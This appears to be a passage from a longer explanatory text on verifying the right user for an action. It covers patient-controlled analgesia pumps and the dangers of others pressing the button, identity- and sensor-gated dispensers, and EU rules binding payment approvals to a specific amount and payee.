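A PIN has one clear advantage over a fingerprint because a sleeping person can't enter it. However, a phone that accepts either one has the weaknesses of both. Apple also requires the passcode to add a new fingerprint, so anyone who knows the passcode can enrol their own finger and pass every later check with a true match.

Gervais suggests asking which actions the fallback should be allowed to approve and matching its controls to each one. Ruth's bank could require only a PIN for a £40 payment, but both a PIN and a phone call for a £4,000 one. He also warns against letting an unreliable sensor exclude legitimate users. If the bank adds the phone call only when a customer uses the PIN, a treasurer whose fingerprints the sensor can't read will have to make that call for every large payment, so the call needs to be quick and easy.

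## What happens when someone else presses a patient's pain pump?

The button of a hospital pain pump usually hangs from a cable at the patient's side. Unlike a phone with a fingerprint sensor, the pump doesn't check who is pressing, and it releases the same dose for anyone. This matters because the main protection against an overdose is that the patient presses the button.

In patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), the patient presses a button to receive a preset dose of pain relief, usually an opioid such as morphine. Doctors introduced it in the 1970s as an alternative to larger, less frequent doses from a nurse. Halliwell's *Patient-controlled analgesia* reports a review of 49 randomised trials with 3,412 patients, most of which compared PCA with injections into the muscle. Patients using PCA rated their pain about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale, and 80 per cent were satisfied, compared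 with 61 per cent of the other patients. About 2 per cent of each group had dangerously slow breathing or low oxygen, so the button did not make opioids noticeably riskier when patients pressed it themselves.

### Three limits and a premise

Staff program the pump before the patient starts. Califano, Caldonazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU*, describe the usual settings, and Halliwell gives typical values for the first two:

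- **The preset dose**, or bolus, is the amount that a successful press releases. The most common in trials is 1 mg.
- **The lockout interval** is the time after each dose during which further presses have no effect. It is usually between five and ten minutes.
- **The hourly maximum** caps the total that the pump can release in an hour, however often someone presses.

These settings limit the drug without measuring its effect on the patient. The prescriber has to choose them in advance, but can't reliably predict how much opioid a particular patient needs for pain relief or how much would endanger them, according to *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* (Ocay, Otis and colleagues, 2018). Limits low enough to be safe for the frailest patient will leave many others in pain.

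Another weakness of the lockout is that a second dose can arrive before the first has reached full strength. Ocay and colleagues note that hospitals commonly set the lockout at six minutes, because most opioids begin to work after about five. But the effect peaks only after 7 to 15 minutes. Morphine also builds up over a much longer period. In a simulation that Halliwell cites, its concentration at the site of action peaked 8 to 24 hours after PCA began.

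A heavily sedated patient stops pressing the button, which usually prevents an overdose. Suppose a nurse sets a pump to release 1 mg of morphine per press, with a ten-minute lockout between doses, and a patient, Daniel, wakes in pain after an operation. He presses at 2:00, 2:10 and 2:20. By 2:30 he is drowsy, and he falls asleep without pressing again. His body clears some of the drug, and if pain wakes him at 3:15, he takes another dose. Engineers would call this a feedback loop, because the effect of earlier doses determines whether he takes the next one.

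Now suppose Daniel's sister is sitting beside him and wants him to sleep through the night. She presses at 2:30 and every ten minutes after that. The pump releases 6 mg an hour, which the prescription allows, and the lockout works. But Daniel's drowsiness no longer affects the dose. He could become unconscious and then stop breathing even though the dose stays within the limits.

Ocay and colleagues also report that, in earlier studies, changing the length of the lockout made little or no difference to pain relief or side effects. This may be because patients who press for themselves stop when they have had enough, so they seldom depend on the lockout. If so, those studies are weak evidence about what the lockout does when someone else presses.

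The feedback applies only to doses the patient asks for. Some pumps also run a background infusion, a steady flow that continues while the patient sleeps. Califano and colleagues warn that in people who are not used to opioids, a background infusion may slow breathing further without improving pain relief.

### What happened to patients

*PCA by proxy* means that someone presses the patient's button without authorisation. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *PCA by Proxy* (2005), an advisory for hospitals, includes one of the worst cases, which came from a national reporting programme rather than from Pennsylvania.

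A 72-year-old woman had surgery for cancer. Her prescription allowed a first dose of 2 mg of morphine and then 1 mg every ten minutes as needed, up to 6 mg an hour. She was restless and agitated in the recovery unit, then barely responsive and unable to say whether she was in pain. Nurses frequently pressed the pump's button for her over the next 48 hours. Her blood pressure fell seriously low and her breathing became very shallow, but the nurses did not recognise morphine poisoning and kept pressing the button. Her heart and breathing stopped, and lack of oxygen damaged her brain. She died several months later without regaining consciousness.

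The hourly maximum would have allowed 288 mg over those two days (6 × 48), in addition to the first dose. The advisory does not give the total she received, which may have been much lower. She was obese and had poor lung capacity, and nobody was monitoring the oxygen in her blood. The hourly limit offered her very little protection, though it might have been reasonable for an alert patient in severe pain, who would probably have stopped pressing long before reaching it.

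A proxy can do harm while staying far below the pump's limits. Tanzi's *Reassess safe practices to avoid PCA-by-proxy events* describes a hospital employee with no clinical licence who was assigned to sit with a confused patient after surgery. He knew the pump could give a dose every six minutes, but no one had told him that only the patient should press the button. He believed she was unable to press it, so he pressed it for her about every half hour, seven times in a four-hour shift. The lockout alone would have allowed 40 doses in that time (240 ÷ 6). He probably thought he was being cautious, but her breathing still slowed a little. She recovered without permanent harm.

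The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US charity that collects reports of drug errors, seems to describe the same case in its advice to the public, *Pain Relief Pumps* (2017). In that version, the patient was a man who was asleep when the companion pressed the button. If he was asleep, he probably would have taken none of the seven doses himself, and comparing them with the 40 that the pump allowed makes them look safer than they were.

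The institute also describes a teenager who died after an operation. His mother pressed the button several times while he slept, believing this would keep him comfortable. He stopped breathing during the night while she dozed beside him. The drug was hydromorphone, about five times as potent as morphine.

Waking the patient first doesn't necessarily make it safe for someone else to press the button. Drug Topics' *USP Drug Safety Review* describes a nurse who woke a patient to ask about pain and then pressed the button for them. The patient became extremely sedated and died. Ocay and colleagues explain that such a check can mislead because speaking to a sedated person rouses them and briefly speeds up their breathing, so they seem more alert than they will be a few minutes after the nurse leaves.

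Each of these people meant to give a dose and thought it would help, so in Norman's terms they made mistakes rather than slips. A stiffer button or a hinged cover would not have stopped them.

A proxy may also leave the patient without pain relief when it's needed. Another patient in the Pennsylvania advisory felt severe pain in his breastbone while staff changed his sheets. When asked whether he had been using his button, he replied, "What button?" A nurse had been pressing it through the night to give him opioid, but nobody had explained the pump to him, so he didn't know he could ask for more.

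### How often does it happen?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often patients are harmed by a proxy press, meaning a press by someone other than the patient. The best-known count comes from a December 2004 alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. *JCAHO* (2005), a trade article, reports the alert's figures. The databases of the US Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, held 6,069 reports of errors with patient-controlled analgesia (PCA). Of these, 460 described some harm to the patient, and a proxy press caused 15 of those. Family members had pressed in 12 cases, a nurse in two and a pharmacist in one. Five of the 460 patients died, one of them after a proxy press by a nurse.

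Fifteen cases are about 3 per cent of the harmful errors in those databases. This percentage does not measure a patient's risk, because the databases do not record how many patients used a pump in the same period. The Joint Commission's own database contained one PCA-by-proxy error. The two counts differ because of who reports to each organisation and why, and they are little guide to what happens at the bedside.

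For a case to enter a voluntary database, someone has to see the press or work out that it happened, recognise it as an error and report it. Several of the known cases came to light largely by chance. A pain specialist in Pennsylvania walked in while a patient's boyfriend was pressing her button; her blood oxygen had fallen to 40 per cent. Staff learned of the companion's seven doses at a change of shift. The man who asked "What button?" revealed a night of proxy presses only because someone asked him about his pain. If a visitor presses twice and the patient wakes up well the next morning, no one may notice.

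A study that follows every patient gives a better idea of the rate. *Acute Pain Management*, a review of the evidence on pain relief, summarises one by Ashburn and colleagues from 1994. Among 3,785 patients with PCA there were 14 critical events, and family members had pressed the button in three of them, or about one patient in 1,260. The categories in the summary add up to 15, so one event may have had two causes. With only three cases, the true rate could easily be a few times higher or lower. The study also counted only critical events, so it left out proxy presses that did no obvious harm.

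Eight of Ashburn's events were programming errors, more than twice the number involving families, so proxy pressing is probably not the main danger of PCA. It still deserves separate attention because it can kill a patient even when two nurses have checked the pump's settings against the prescription, a check that can catch programming errors.

It is also unclear whether the problem has become less common. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices says that deaths like the teenager's have "greatly lessened", but it gives no figures and adds that proxy pressing continues. The Joint Commission's president said in 2004 that training staff and families could "virtually" eliminate these errors, and the Commission suggested warning tags on the buttons. *JCAHO alert gives new recommendations for PCA* (2005) describes a hospital system in Georgia that planned to put signs on its pumps and allowed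 only the patient to press the button. The companion's case shows that training has to reach everyone who sits with a patient, including staff who have no role in giving drugs.

### When someone else is supposed to press

If only the patient may press the button, some patients can't use the pump. Children under about five generally don't understand that the button brings relief, and adults with delirium or dementia may not either. Other patients can't move their hands well enough to press it. These patients still need pain relief, and the older alternatives can mean waiting for a nurse to prepare each dose.

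The American Society for Pain Management Nursing (ASPMN) therefore supports what it calls authorised agent-controlled analgesia. A prescriber authorises a particular person to press the button for a patient who can't, and the hospital trains that person. The agent may be the nurse responsible for the patient, or a parent or other caregiver. The *ASPMN Position Statement* (2024) renews this support and continues to reject PCA by proxy. The society's positions are recommendations without legal force.

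An earlier version, by Wuhrman, Cooney and colleagues (2007), in *Authorized and Unauthorized (“PCA by Proxy”) Dosing of Analgesic Infusion Pumps*, sets out the arrangement in detail:

- The medical order must state whether the patient or an agent controls the pump. It can't be both.
- Only one agent is on duty at a time, though the hospital may appoint others to give that person a rest.
- A caregiver who acts as agent must be an adult who is consistently with the patient. A health professional must train each agent, and one caregiver may not train another.
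- The agent presses when an awake patient shows signs of pain, or before something painful such as a change of dressing. The agent does not press if the patient is asleep, hard to wake or breathing abnormally, or in order to calm the patient or help them sleep.
- A label on the pump, bed or chart tells staff about the arrangement. Other visitors must not press, even when the agent has left the room.
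- Nurses continue to assess the patient, and must stop any agent whose ability they doubt.

Most of these rules are meant to replace the feedback that is lost when someone else presses the button. When Daniel controls his own pump, drowsiness automatically stops him from taking the next dose. An agent has to notice the drowsiness and decide not to press, which is harder at four in the morning beside a child who has been crying. The rules would have prohibited nearly everything the teenager's mother did, since she pressed the button while he slept and to keep him comfortable. But for a dying or unresponsive patient, the prescriber may set different conditions after discussing with the family that relieving pain could also hasten death.

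The largest study of the practice, *Nurse-controlled analgesia (NCA) following major surgery in 10,000 patients* (2010), followed 10,079 patients at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London between 1996 and 2008. Half were younger than two years and four months. Nurses gave them morphine under the hospital's standard dosing and monitoring protocols, for an average of nearly 44 hours per patient. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* (Cravero, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) reports 39 serious events, or about one patient in 260. These children needed resuscitation and naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids, but none of them died.

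The risk was much higher for newborns, at 2.5 per cent. Those who had a serious event had not received significantly more morphine than the others, which again suggests that a dose limit alone is not enough to identify who is in danger.

London's 39 events in 10,079 patients and Ashburn's three in 3,785 don't show that authorised pressing is more dangerous, because the two figures count different things. The London figure includes every serious event during treatment, whatever the cause, among very young children after major surgery, while Ashburn's includes only events in which a family member had pressed. A fair comparison would need similar patients in both groups, which is difficult to arrange because agents press for people who can't press for themselves. In a study by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, summarised in *Acute Pain Management*, emergency treatment was more common when nurses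 or doctors controlled the pump, but the children in that group were younger and had more other illnesses.

Specialists interpret this evidence somewhat differently. Cravero and colleagues consider nurse and parent control about as safe and effective as ordinary PCA if the hospital has an approved programme with training and monitoring. Ocay and colleagues consider nurse control less safe than PCA, and say it is potentially "highly dangerous" for anyone other than a nurse to press the button for the patient. The London results support the use of trained nurses in a specialist hospital but provide no evidence about parents.

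The studies of parents are far smaller. Cravero and colleagues describe a one-year study of 212 children whose parents or nurses pressed the pump button after extensive standardised training; 4 per cent of the children had minor adverse events. In a study of 107 infants and preschool children, two (1.9 per cent) needed naloxone. Studies this small can show that the practice is workable, but they cannot measure the risk of a rare death.

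Even a careful person who presses the pump for a patient has to guess how much pain the patient is in. In a trial of PCA after spinal surgery, nurses who controlled the pump rated patients' pain lower than the patients did, and gave less opioid than patients who controlled their own pumps gave themselves. UW Health, an American hospital system, warns family members that misreading the signs can lead to too little medicine as well as too much.

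### Who counts as the right person?

UW Health uses "PCA by proxy" for the approved arrangement in which a relative presses the button, which is confusing because ASPMN reserves that term for the unapproved one. Wuhrman and colleagues report that after the 2004 alert many hospitals stopped using authorised agents altogether, although the Joint Commission had stated that its warning did not cover them. Patients who could not press the button themselves lost a method of pain relief because of errors made by unauthorised people.

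The two practices look identical at the pump, because in both a parent presses a button and a sleeping or waking child receives a dose. They differ in whether a prescription names an agent and whether that person has been trained in when to hold back. A job title is not enough. The nurses who pressed for the 72-year-old were health professionals with every reason to be at the bedside, but she was a poor candidate for PCA and they lacked adequate tools for assessing her. The pumps in both places would have registered a press by a nurse, but the nurses in London worked under a protocol that specified the doses and the monitoring.

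Identity alone therefore cannot determine who should be allowed to press a pain pump's button. Ocay and colleagues suggest a button that responds only to a radio tag on the patient's thumb. This would have blocked the boyfriend in Pennsylvania, but it would also block a trained mother acting on a doctor's order unless the hospital could register her too.

The hospital would then have to keep that registration up to date. Under UW Health's rules, staff check every shift that the relative still understands how to act safely, and a relative who leaves the bedside cannot hand the button to someone else. Wuhrman and colleagues want the prescriber to switch to ordinary PCA as soon as the patient can manage it. After the switch, the mother who pressed correctly on Tuesday morning is no longer allowed to press, even though neither her identity nor her knowledge has changed.

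## Can a medical device recognise the right user at the right moment?

A pump that recognised its patient's finger would not have responded when the teenager's mother pressed the button, but it would not have detected that he was asleep. The safety of an opioid dose depends on who asks for it and on the patient's condition at that moment, which can change within minutes. Some designers therefore add a context gate, a check on the state of the person or the surroundings that must pass before a confirmed action runs.

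CareFusion, an American company, has applied for a patent on a pain pump that would check both the user and the moment. In *Secure Patient-Controlled Analgesia*, Burgess, Ferner and colleagues (2021) describe a handheld button with a fingerprint reader, connected to a pump that also takes readings from sensors on the patient. They claim that this protects patients by "eliminating the risk of PCA by proxy", in which someone other than the patient presses the button. Hospitals have already used simpler devices that recognise a wristband or a tag on the thumb and dispense tablets. CareFusion's pump is meant to do more, but results from patients have been published only for the simpler devices.

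### From fingerprint to dose

While setting up the pump, a clinician scans a staff badge and the patient's wristband, and the patient puts a finger on the reader so that the system can store the print or check it against an earlier one. Each request for a dose then goes through five steps:

1. The patient presses the button and gives a fingerprint, either at the same moment or within a set period, such as ten seconds.
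2. The system compares the print with those it holds for people allowed to operate this pump.
3. It identifies the drug in the pump and looks up how much the patient has recently received. If the total is too high, or the lockout has not ended, it refuses the request.
4. Sensors measure the patient's brain activity, heart, blood oxygen, breathing or movement, and the system compares the readings with its criteria for that drug.
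5. If the readings pass, the pump releases the dose. If they don't, it withholds the dose and can alert a clinician.

The time limit requires the button press to come soon after the fingerprint scan. Without it, Daniel could touch the reader at noon and his sister could press the button at 12:30. They could still do it together within ten seconds, with his finger on the reader and her thumb on the button. Another version puts the reader inside the button, so a single finger has to do both.

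The check on recent doses depends on what staff entered earlier. The pump may identify the drug it holds only by the name a clinician typed, so a wrong entry could make it apply the wrong limits. An error with the wristband might be harder to notice. If the clinician scans another patient's band and then takes Daniel's print, the system could store his fingerprint under the other patient's name. Daniel's finger would then match the stored print at every later check, but the pump would compare his doses with the other patient's history.

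The check on the patient's condition is looser than the company's promise suggests. The broadest claim in the application requires only that the patient's state meet some predetermined criteria, so a pump could fit that claim without ever checking whether the patient was awake. A narrower claim lists consciousness as one possible criterion. The criteria can also be alternatives, so a pump might release a drug if either the brain signal or the breathing rate looks right.

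Burgess and colleagues also interpret movement in conflicting ways. In one example, the pump may withhold a dose from a patient who is moving, "for safety reasons". In another, it withholds a dose from a patient who has not moved for a while, because he may be asleep. Elsewhere they count movement in favour of a dose, as a sign of discomfort, and they mention a drug that the pump could deliver as long as the patient keeps still. Any of these rules might suit some drug and patient. But a man writhing in pain and a man whose visitor is shifting his pillows could produce much the same signal, and the designer has to decide in advance what it means.

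The blood oxygen example seems to contain a drafting error. It mentions readings below 85 per cent, then has the pump reject a request when the drug is *not* contraindicated at the patient's current oxygen level. As written, the pump would refuse patients whose oxygen level gives no reason to withhold the drug. Burgess and colleagues presumably meant that it should reject requests when the drug is contraindicated.

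Some versions also estimate how much discomfort the patient is in from signals such as heart rate, breathing and brain activity. The pump may withhold the dose if the estimate is too low, or reduce it for somebody who is awake, still and apparently comfortable. This changes who decides how much relief the patient needs. A patient who lies still because every movement hurts might get less relief from this pump than from an ordinary one.

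The application also includes a button that releases a larger dose when the user presses harder or for longer. This removes part of the protection that a preset dose provides. An anxious relative might press hard, and a weak patient might not be able to.

### Would it stop a proxy?

Burgess and colleagues base their promise on fingerprints, which "cannot be easily copied". The relatives and staff in the reported cases did not need to copy anything, because the button worked for anyone. The application also says that another person may give a proxy dose "accidentally", but most of these relatives and staff pressed the button on purpose.

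A fingerprint reader would still have helped, because it would have rejected the fingerprints of the boyfriend in Pennsylvania, the hospital employee and the teenager's mother. To get round it, the mother would have had to lift her sleeping son's hand and push his finger down. Some relatives would do that, but others would probably hesitate and might ask a nurse why the pump made it so difficult.

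If she did guide his hand, the print would match, and his safety would depend on the sensors. Brain activity could reveal that he was asleep, but only if he was wearing electrodes, which patients on an ordinary surgical ward usually aren't. A motion sensor could register her moving his arm as his own movement. In one version, the sensors are in the handheld control and switch on only after the request, so they might measure the movement of her hand along with his.

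A spoken test might work better. Burgess and colleagues suggest that the pump could ask aloud, "What is your pain level?", and interpret the reply. A sleeping patient wouldn't answer, but his mother could answer for him unless the pump could tell their voices apart. The question might also wake him just long enough to pass the test, as a nurse's question can.

Even an accurate reading shows the patient's condition before the drug has acted. A patient can be awake and breathing normally when he presses the button, but in danger once the dose reaches its full effect. The gate lowers this risk by blocking doses for patients who are already in a poor state, but it can't eliminate the risk.

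The system can also store the fingerprints of doctors, nurses and caregivers as authorised users, which hospitals would need for patients who can't press the button themselves. But the nurses who kept pressing for the 72-year-old woman might well have been on the list, and the fingerprint reader would then have accepted them. The sensors could have helped her far more by detecting her shallow breathing. But if a prescriber has authorised someone to relieve the pain of a dying, unresponsive patient, a pump that uses them to check for consciousness would withhold the doses the prescriber ordered.

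An injured finger causes the opposite problem, preventing the right person from getting a dose. After an operation, a patient may have a bandaged hand, swollen fingers or an oxygen sensor clipped over the fingertip used for identification. Burgess and colleagues allow for other methods, including face recognition, a retina scan and a passcode, which they oddly list as biometric. A passcode would work with a bandaged hand, but a relative could learn it. After a failed match, the pump may also sound an alarm and log an unauthorised attempt, so a patient with a damp finger could be left in pain and wrongly recorded as trying to misuse it.

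Sensor failures can block a safe dose or allow a dangerous one. An oxygen clip that slips off may give a low reading or none, and the pump may withhold pain relief from a patient who is wide awake. A sensor that keeps reporting normal values could let a dose through while the patient's breathing slows. Whoever configures the pump has to decide what it should do when a signal is missing. Refusing every request protects against overdose but leaves the patient in pain whenever a wire comes loose, while allowing the request removes the safety check when staff know least about the patient.

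These are predictions about a design, and so is the company's promise. A patent application describes what an inventor wants the exclusive right to make, and the inventor can file one without showing that the invention makes patients safer. Burgess and colleagues report no trial, and the Canadian patent record lists their document as an application, with no date of issue. Another patent document, *Infusion Pump*, also describes a fingerprint reader in the patient's button. In its summary, the pump delivers a dose if the print matches one already loaded. The summary doesn't mention any check on the patient's condition.

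### Pumps that pause when breathing slows

A check at the button works only when somebody presses it, so it can't stop a background infusion or help a patient who deteriorates ten minutes after a dose. A continuous monitor can do both if it can pause the pump. Burgess and colleagues describe a pump connected to two such monitors. One is a pulse oximeter, which estimates how much of the blood's capacity for oxygen is in use. The other measures carbon dioxide in the patient's exhaled breath, which also shows the breathing rate. When the readings cross certain limits, the pump stops giving the drug.

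False alarms are the difficulty with using these sensors to pause the pump. Burgess and colleagues explain that manufacturers often sell the sensors with built-in alarm rules. Hospitals may have used these alarms to pause the pump in the past, and Burgess and colleagues write that this led to false alarms and unnecessary pauses. They give no figures, and a company seeking a patent has a reason to find fault with older arrangements, but the complaint is plausible. A false alarm that only calls a nurse wastes her time, but one that also stops the pump deprives the patient of pain relief.

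Even a fairly good monitor could produce more false pauses than true ones, because dangerous breathing is uncommon. In the trials of PCA, about 2 per cent of patients developed dangerously slow breathing or low oxygen, which would be 20 patients in a hospital that put 1,000 on these pumps. Suppose, using invented error rates, that the monitor catches 19 of the 20 but wrongly pauses the pump at least once for a tenth of the other 980. Staff would see 19 patients with a justified pause and 98 with only false ones. To reduce the 98 to 19, the monitor would have to wrongly pause the pump for fewer than one in fifty of the patients who were breathing normally.

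Burgess and colleagues propose that the pump pause according to its own set of limits, separate from the rules for the monitor's alarms. The monitor would still sound its alarms and call for help as before. After enough false pauses, staff on a busy ward might be tempted to disconnect the monitor, but the paper rejects this because the patient would also lose its ordinary alarms.

The pump's limits could also take account of the patient's medical record. For example, low oxygen readings can be normal for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. The pump could start with lower limits for these patients, and a clinician could adjust them after seeing how the patient responds. This should prevent many needless pauses, but an error in the record, such as another patient's diagnosis, could leave a patient with limits that are too lax.

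Readings also jump when a patient moves or coughs. Averaging them over a longer period smooths out brief dips, but makes the pump slower to react to a real one. Burgess and colleagues mention unfiltered readings as a possible backup, but concede that these would bring back the nuisance pauses.

Nardi-Hiebl, Eberhart and colleagues (2020), doctors who reviewed the field in *Quo Vadis PCA?*, treated automatic feedback as a possible addition to PCA. They listed real-time monitoring among "imaginable developments" and wrote only that linking it to the device might be beneficial. They also pointed out that the pump doesn't prevent anyone from diverting the drug through the catheter once it has been released, a limit that applies to every check at the button.

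### Wristbands and thumb tags

The dispensers that hospitals have used identify an object attached to the patient. Avancen, a company founded by the cancer doctor Sharon Conley, made one of the earlier ones, Medication on Demand, for people who had moved from a drip to pills. RFID Journal's *RFID Device Lets Patients Administer Their Own Pain Meds* (2008) reports that her first version had only a button and a timer, so anyone could have pressed it. Conley later put a radio tag, a small chip that a nearby reader can identify without contact, in the patient's wristband.

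A nurse opens the pill dispenser with a staff card, loads a sealed tray of pills, and programs the dose and interval. A green light comes on when the next pill is due. The patient sets a dial to rate their pain from 1 to 10 and passes their wristband over the reader. The compartment opens to give a single pill and closes after 45 seconds, according to Florida Trend's *Popping Pills*.

The wristband's antenna runs through its clasp. Removing the band requires cutting it, which disconnects the antenna from the chip, so nobody else can use it afterwards. This doesn't help if somebody else moves the patient's arm while the band is still on. The dispenser also hangs on a drip stand, so a visitor could wheel it over to a sleeping patient's wrist and have 45 seconds to pick up the pill.

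A sleeping person can't readily swallow a tablet, so a pill dispenser gives some protection against the accident that killed the teenager, however it identifies the patient. The greater risk is theft, because the visitor can pocket the pill and the dispenser will log it as taken by the patient.

Little of the published evidence on Medication on Demand concerns this risk. In a 2006 trial at a Florida hospital, 95 per cent of cancer patients found the device easy to use and said it gave them better control of their pain, and 84 per cent of nurses said it saved time. These are the company's figures, and RFID Journal does not give the number of people in the trial. An announcement in Pharmacy Purchasing & Products, a trade magazine, later said that nobody had reported slowed breathing or stolen medication among the first 1,000 patients.

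The absence of reports in 1,000 patients is weaker evidence than it sounds. If Medication on Demand caused serious harm as often as family members did in Ashburn's study of pain pumps, about once in 1,260 patients, there would still be a 45 per cent chance of seeing no case among 1,000. Stolen pills are also harder to detect than slowed breathing, so the absence of reports is even weaker evidence that none were stolen.

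Zalviso, a handheld dispenser made by AcelRx, moved the tag from the wrist to the thumb to check that the right thumb was on the dispenser. It released tiny tablets of sufentanil, a potent opioid, to dissolve under the tongue, at least 20 minutes apart. Nardi-Hiebl and colleagues explain that the thumb tag linked the dispenser to one patient to prevent misuse, but that the device could not stop someone from collecting tablets instead of taking them.

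*Sublingual sufentanil tablet system Zalviso® for postoperative analgesia after knee replacement* (Scardino, D'Amato and colleagues, 2018) reports on 95 patients who used the device in an Italian hospital. They took an average of about 18 tablets each over roughly 48 hours, although the lockout between tablets would have allowed up to 144. As with pumps, the patients' own restraint kept the dose down far more than the lockout did. Two patients stopped using the device because it malfunctioned, and another two because it didn't relieve their pain.

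Malfunctions had already delayed the product in the United States. In 2014 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, declined to approve it as it stood. BioCentury's *Zalviso regulatory update* (2014), drawing on the company's account, reports that the agency wanted data showing fewer optical errors. The tamper-detection mechanism was causing those errors, so a safeguard against unauthorised use was creating problems for the intended user. The FDA also asked for clearer instructions on handling missing tablets. BioCentury's *Zalviso sufentanil regulatory update* (2015) reports that the agency requested another trial the following year to assess the risk of failed dispensing and of tablets coming out by accident.

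AcelRx ran that kind of trial with 320 patients. Its *Protocol IAP312 Amendment #1* requires staff to check every two hours for misplaced tablets, meaning tablets that the device had dispensed by accident or that had ended up outside the patient's mouth. AcelRx reported in *Zalviso® US* that the dispenser failed to deliver at a rate of 2.2 per cent. The two-hourly checks can find a tablet that has fallen into the bedclothes, but they are less likely to find one that somebody has hidden, the form of misuse that worried Nardi-Hiebl and colleagues.

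Zalviso reached the European market in 2015. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Zalviso* page, the European Commission withdrew the product's authorisation in August 2022 because the company holding it had decided to stop selling Zalviso for commercial reasons. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that the thumb tag failed.

### A pill that the patient has to suck

The PCoA Acute dispenser, from Dosentrx, tracks a pill almost to the patient's mouth. The patient presses a button on the bedside unit and holds up a wristband with a radio tag. If a pill is due, the patient takes out a small box that releases the pill only when the patient sucks on its mouthpiece.

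Having to suck on the mouthpiece checks the patient's physical state without electrodes, because someone who is fast asleep can't suck on request and nobody can do it for them. But the mouthpiece can't identify who is using it. The patient takes the box out after the wristband check, so somebody else could apparently take it and suck out the pill. A patient could also keep the pill in a cheek and save it, as with Zalviso.

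Wirz, Conrad and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel Technology for Oral Patient-Controlled Analgesia*, tested the dispenser in three German hospitals. They compared 27 patients who used it with 43 who asked a nurse for each pill. Another six patients joined the dispenser group but never used the device, and the researchers left them out of the results. All 27 users obtained their pills, which is 82 per cent of the 33 who joined.

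The device refused all 27 requests that patients made during locked periods. Nurses could override the lock with a security code if a doctor approved, and they released ten extra pills this way. The average wait for a pill fell from 8.6 minutes with a nurse to 1.2 minutes with the dispenser.

Patients with the dispenser also took more opioid, an average of 5 pills each, compared with 1.67 in the other group. Wirz and colleagues describe this as a 67 per cent increase, but by their averages it is three times as many. They interpret it as better compliance with treatment, which may be right, since patients who have to ask a busy nurse often go without. But when patients take an opioid only as needed, taking more is not in itself a benefit, and the study did not record common side effects such as nausea and dizziness.

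None of the study's safety outcomes tested the identity check. The researchers looked for double doses, damaged pills, pills inhaled during suction and severe adverse events, and found none. They did not have a colleague try to get a pill with a patient's wristband, or ask whether any visitor had. The statement that the device dispenses only to "the prescribed patient" therefore describes what its designers intended.

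A later study gives a better idea of how often the right patient had trouble with the device. Wirz, Seidensticker and Shtrichman (2021), in *Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)*, reviewed the records of 44 patients who had used the dispenser and 61 who had used an ordinary intravenous pump. Sixteen of the dispenser's users (36.4 per cent) had difficulties, compared with 12 of the pump's (19.7 per cent). Eight of those 16 had trouble with the way the pill is taken, mainly the suction. Three system errors are reported in the text but four in the table, and the categories add up to 16 only if there were four.

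The researchers call the two devices comparable because the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.056). But with so few patients, the result is equally consistent with the dispenser causing more trouble. The researchers expected some of the trouble to pass, since the device was new and they had already corrected several faults. Dosentrx employed one author of each study and has a commercial interest in the comparison.

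Eight failures among 44 people is a high rate for a check that is meant to let the right person through. In a fingerprint system, these would count as refusing the owner. The pump caused different problems, mainly catheters that slipped out of place, so a hospital would face interruptions with either option, though of different kinds.

### Body, object, state and intention

The trials also included few of the patients for whom proxy pressing is most tempting. The first German study enrolled only people who could understand and complete a questionnaire, and excluded anyone who couldn't swallow medicine. Scardino and colleagues excluded patients with cognitive or psychiatric disorders. These rules make sense for testing a device that patients operate themselves, but they leave out the confused woman in the recovery unit and the patient who doesn't know what the button is for. Results on ease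 of use among alert adults are poor evidence about either of them.

Each device described here relies on an action that usually accompanies wanting the dose, such as pressing a button, setting a pain dial, answering a question or sucking on a mouthpiece. None measures the wish itself. These actions differ in how easily someone else can perform them. A relative can press a button or turn a dial to 8 without the patient's knowledge, but can't suck a pill into the patient's mouth. Designers can choose an action that is harder to fake, but then more patients who want the drug will go without it because they can't perform the action.

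Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Combining a wristband with a thumb tag would add little protection, because a visitor who can move a sleeping patient's arm can satisfy both. A wristband and suction work better together, because the band makes it harder for a stranger to start the process and the suction stops a relative from giving the pill to someone who is asleep.

| Method | What it identifies | How it can still go wrong |
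|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint reader in the button | A body: a finger that staff have enrolled | A relative guides the finger of a sleeping patient |
| Wristband that staff scan during set-up | An object: the band in front of the scanner | A clinician scans another patient's band |
| Wristband that stops working when cut | An object: a band still closed around a wrist | A visitor holds the dispenser to the wrist and takes the pill |
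| Thumb tag | An object: the tag linked to this dispenser | The patient saves up tablets |
| Oxygen, breathing, movement or brain sensors | A state: readings within set limits | A sensor fails, or the patient's condition worsens after the dose |
| Mouthpiece that needs suction | A state: someone awake enough to suck | Another person sucks out the pill |
| Button press, pain dial or spoken answer | An intention, indirectly: an action that usually expresses a request | Someone else presses, turns the dial or answers |

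## How is a confirmation tied to the exact action that follows?

The button on a pain pump can release only the dose that staff have programmed, but a tap on "approve" in a banking app or an AI agent's window approves whatever action the system attaches to it. That could be the wrong action, or one that changed after the tap. Binding prevents this by making a confirmation valid for only one specified action.

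### Amount and payee

European law already requires a form of binding, called dynamic linking, for payments that customers make remotely. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) gives the higher risk of fraud in such payments as the reason. Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets these requirements:

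- The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- The bank may accept the code only for the amount and payee that the payer originally agreed to, and any change to either makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the details on the screen from tampering. The rules don't prescribe a technology, so the code can be a one-time password or a digital signature like the one Ruth's phone produces.

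Suppose Ruth approves a £4,000 payment to her builder, and malicious software changes the amount to £9,000 before the instruction reaches the bank. Ruth's code is for the £4,000 payment, so it doesn't match the instruction, and the bank must refuse it. Dynamic linking doesn't help if a criminal has already put their own account details on the builder's invoice, because Ruth then approves a payment to the criminal's account and her code matches it.

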